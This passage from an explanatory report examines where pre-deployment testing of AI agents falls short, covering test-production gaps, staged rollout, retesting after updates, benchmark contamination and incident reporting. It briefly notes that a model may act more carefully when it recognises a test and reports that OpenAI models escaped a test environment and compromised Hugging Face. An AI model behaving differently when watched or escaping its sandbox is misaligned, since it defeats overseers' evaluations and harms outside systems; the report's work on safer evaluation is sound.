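Financial regulators have taken different approaches. Hsu and colleagues report that in April 2026 US banking agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance on model risk. Three months later, Singapore's monetary authority published a scheme for checking an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. A company can therefore find advice on measuring and containing an agent, but it still has to decide for itself how many accidents are acceptable.

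### Where testing before deployment falls short

#### Test environments differ from production

A copy of a production system rarely has the same data, traffic, permissions and forgotten credentials as the original. Hsu and colleagues want the known differences reported with every result, which at least helps readers see where to be skeptical. A model may also behave more carefully than in ordinary use if it identifies the task as a likely test.

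Making the test more realistic also creates risks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using AI systems to attack controls only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

Staged rollout is the best available answer because it makes early use part of the test. An agent could begin by reading the live system and proposing changes for a person to carry out. If that goes well, it could make changes that are easy to reverse, and later a few narrowly defined changes that are hard to reverse. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time and not counting evidence from one class toward another, so a hundred good pull requests would not count toward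 letting an agent delete storage volumes.

Rollout produces statistics slowly. Three months at 2,000 sessions a month without an accident gives 6,000 sessions, which rules out only accident rates above one in 2,000. The main advantage of rollout is that the agent runs on the real system while the damage it can do is still small.

#### Every update weakens the old results

The Princeton researchers recommend retesting at regular intervals because they found that newer models are not always more reliable. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model, for example if the new harness shortens long sessions differently. Hsu and colleagues would void a profile if a change to the model or harness could alter the tested behavior, or if the agent gains a more dangerous kind of action or loses an important control. They haven't settled which changes need a full retest and which need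 only a partial one.

A small set of standard scenarios can catch an update that makes failures common, but it can miss one that makes rare failures ten times as frequent. If an update makes an agent fail in 1% of dangerous situations, 300 runs will show at least one failure about 95% of the time. If it raises the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, 300 runs will show a failure only about 26% of the time. After an update, it therefore makes sense to rerun the quick checks on permissions immediately and move the agent back a stage until it has built up a new record.

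#### Published tests become training targets

Once a test is public, its scenarios can end up in training data, and vendors have a reason to improve their scores on it. Users benefit if a vendor's model learns to look inside any storage volume before deleting it, but the score is misleading if the model learns only to recognize the volume in the test.

Hidden scenarios are the usual remedy. Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden set that changes over time for comparisons between institutions. NIST's new evaluation program keeps its test data from the models it evaluates, although it starts with models that interpret images. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders find it harder to scrutinize private methods and data. Test builders could reduce both problems by publishing the scoring rules and retired scenarios and keeping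 only the current scenarios private. A company can also write a few scenarios from its own near-misses, which no vendor has seen.

#### Incident reports need denominators

Reports from actual use can reveal failures that no test builder thought of. The Princeton researchers suggest a reporting system modeled on aviation's, with structured, anonymous reports that each identify the kind of reliability that failed. NIST, NSA and CISA also include notifying the government and sharing information publicly among their practices.

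Such reports would be far more informative if they included the total number of sessions run. A hundred teams that each run 2,000 sessions a month would accumulate 30,000 in less than five days, and those sessions would be much more varied than 30,000 variants written by one test builder. Sessions would have to be counted separately for each version of the model and harness. Those in which the agent could change production would also need a separate count, because harmless editing sessions would otherwise dilute the rate.
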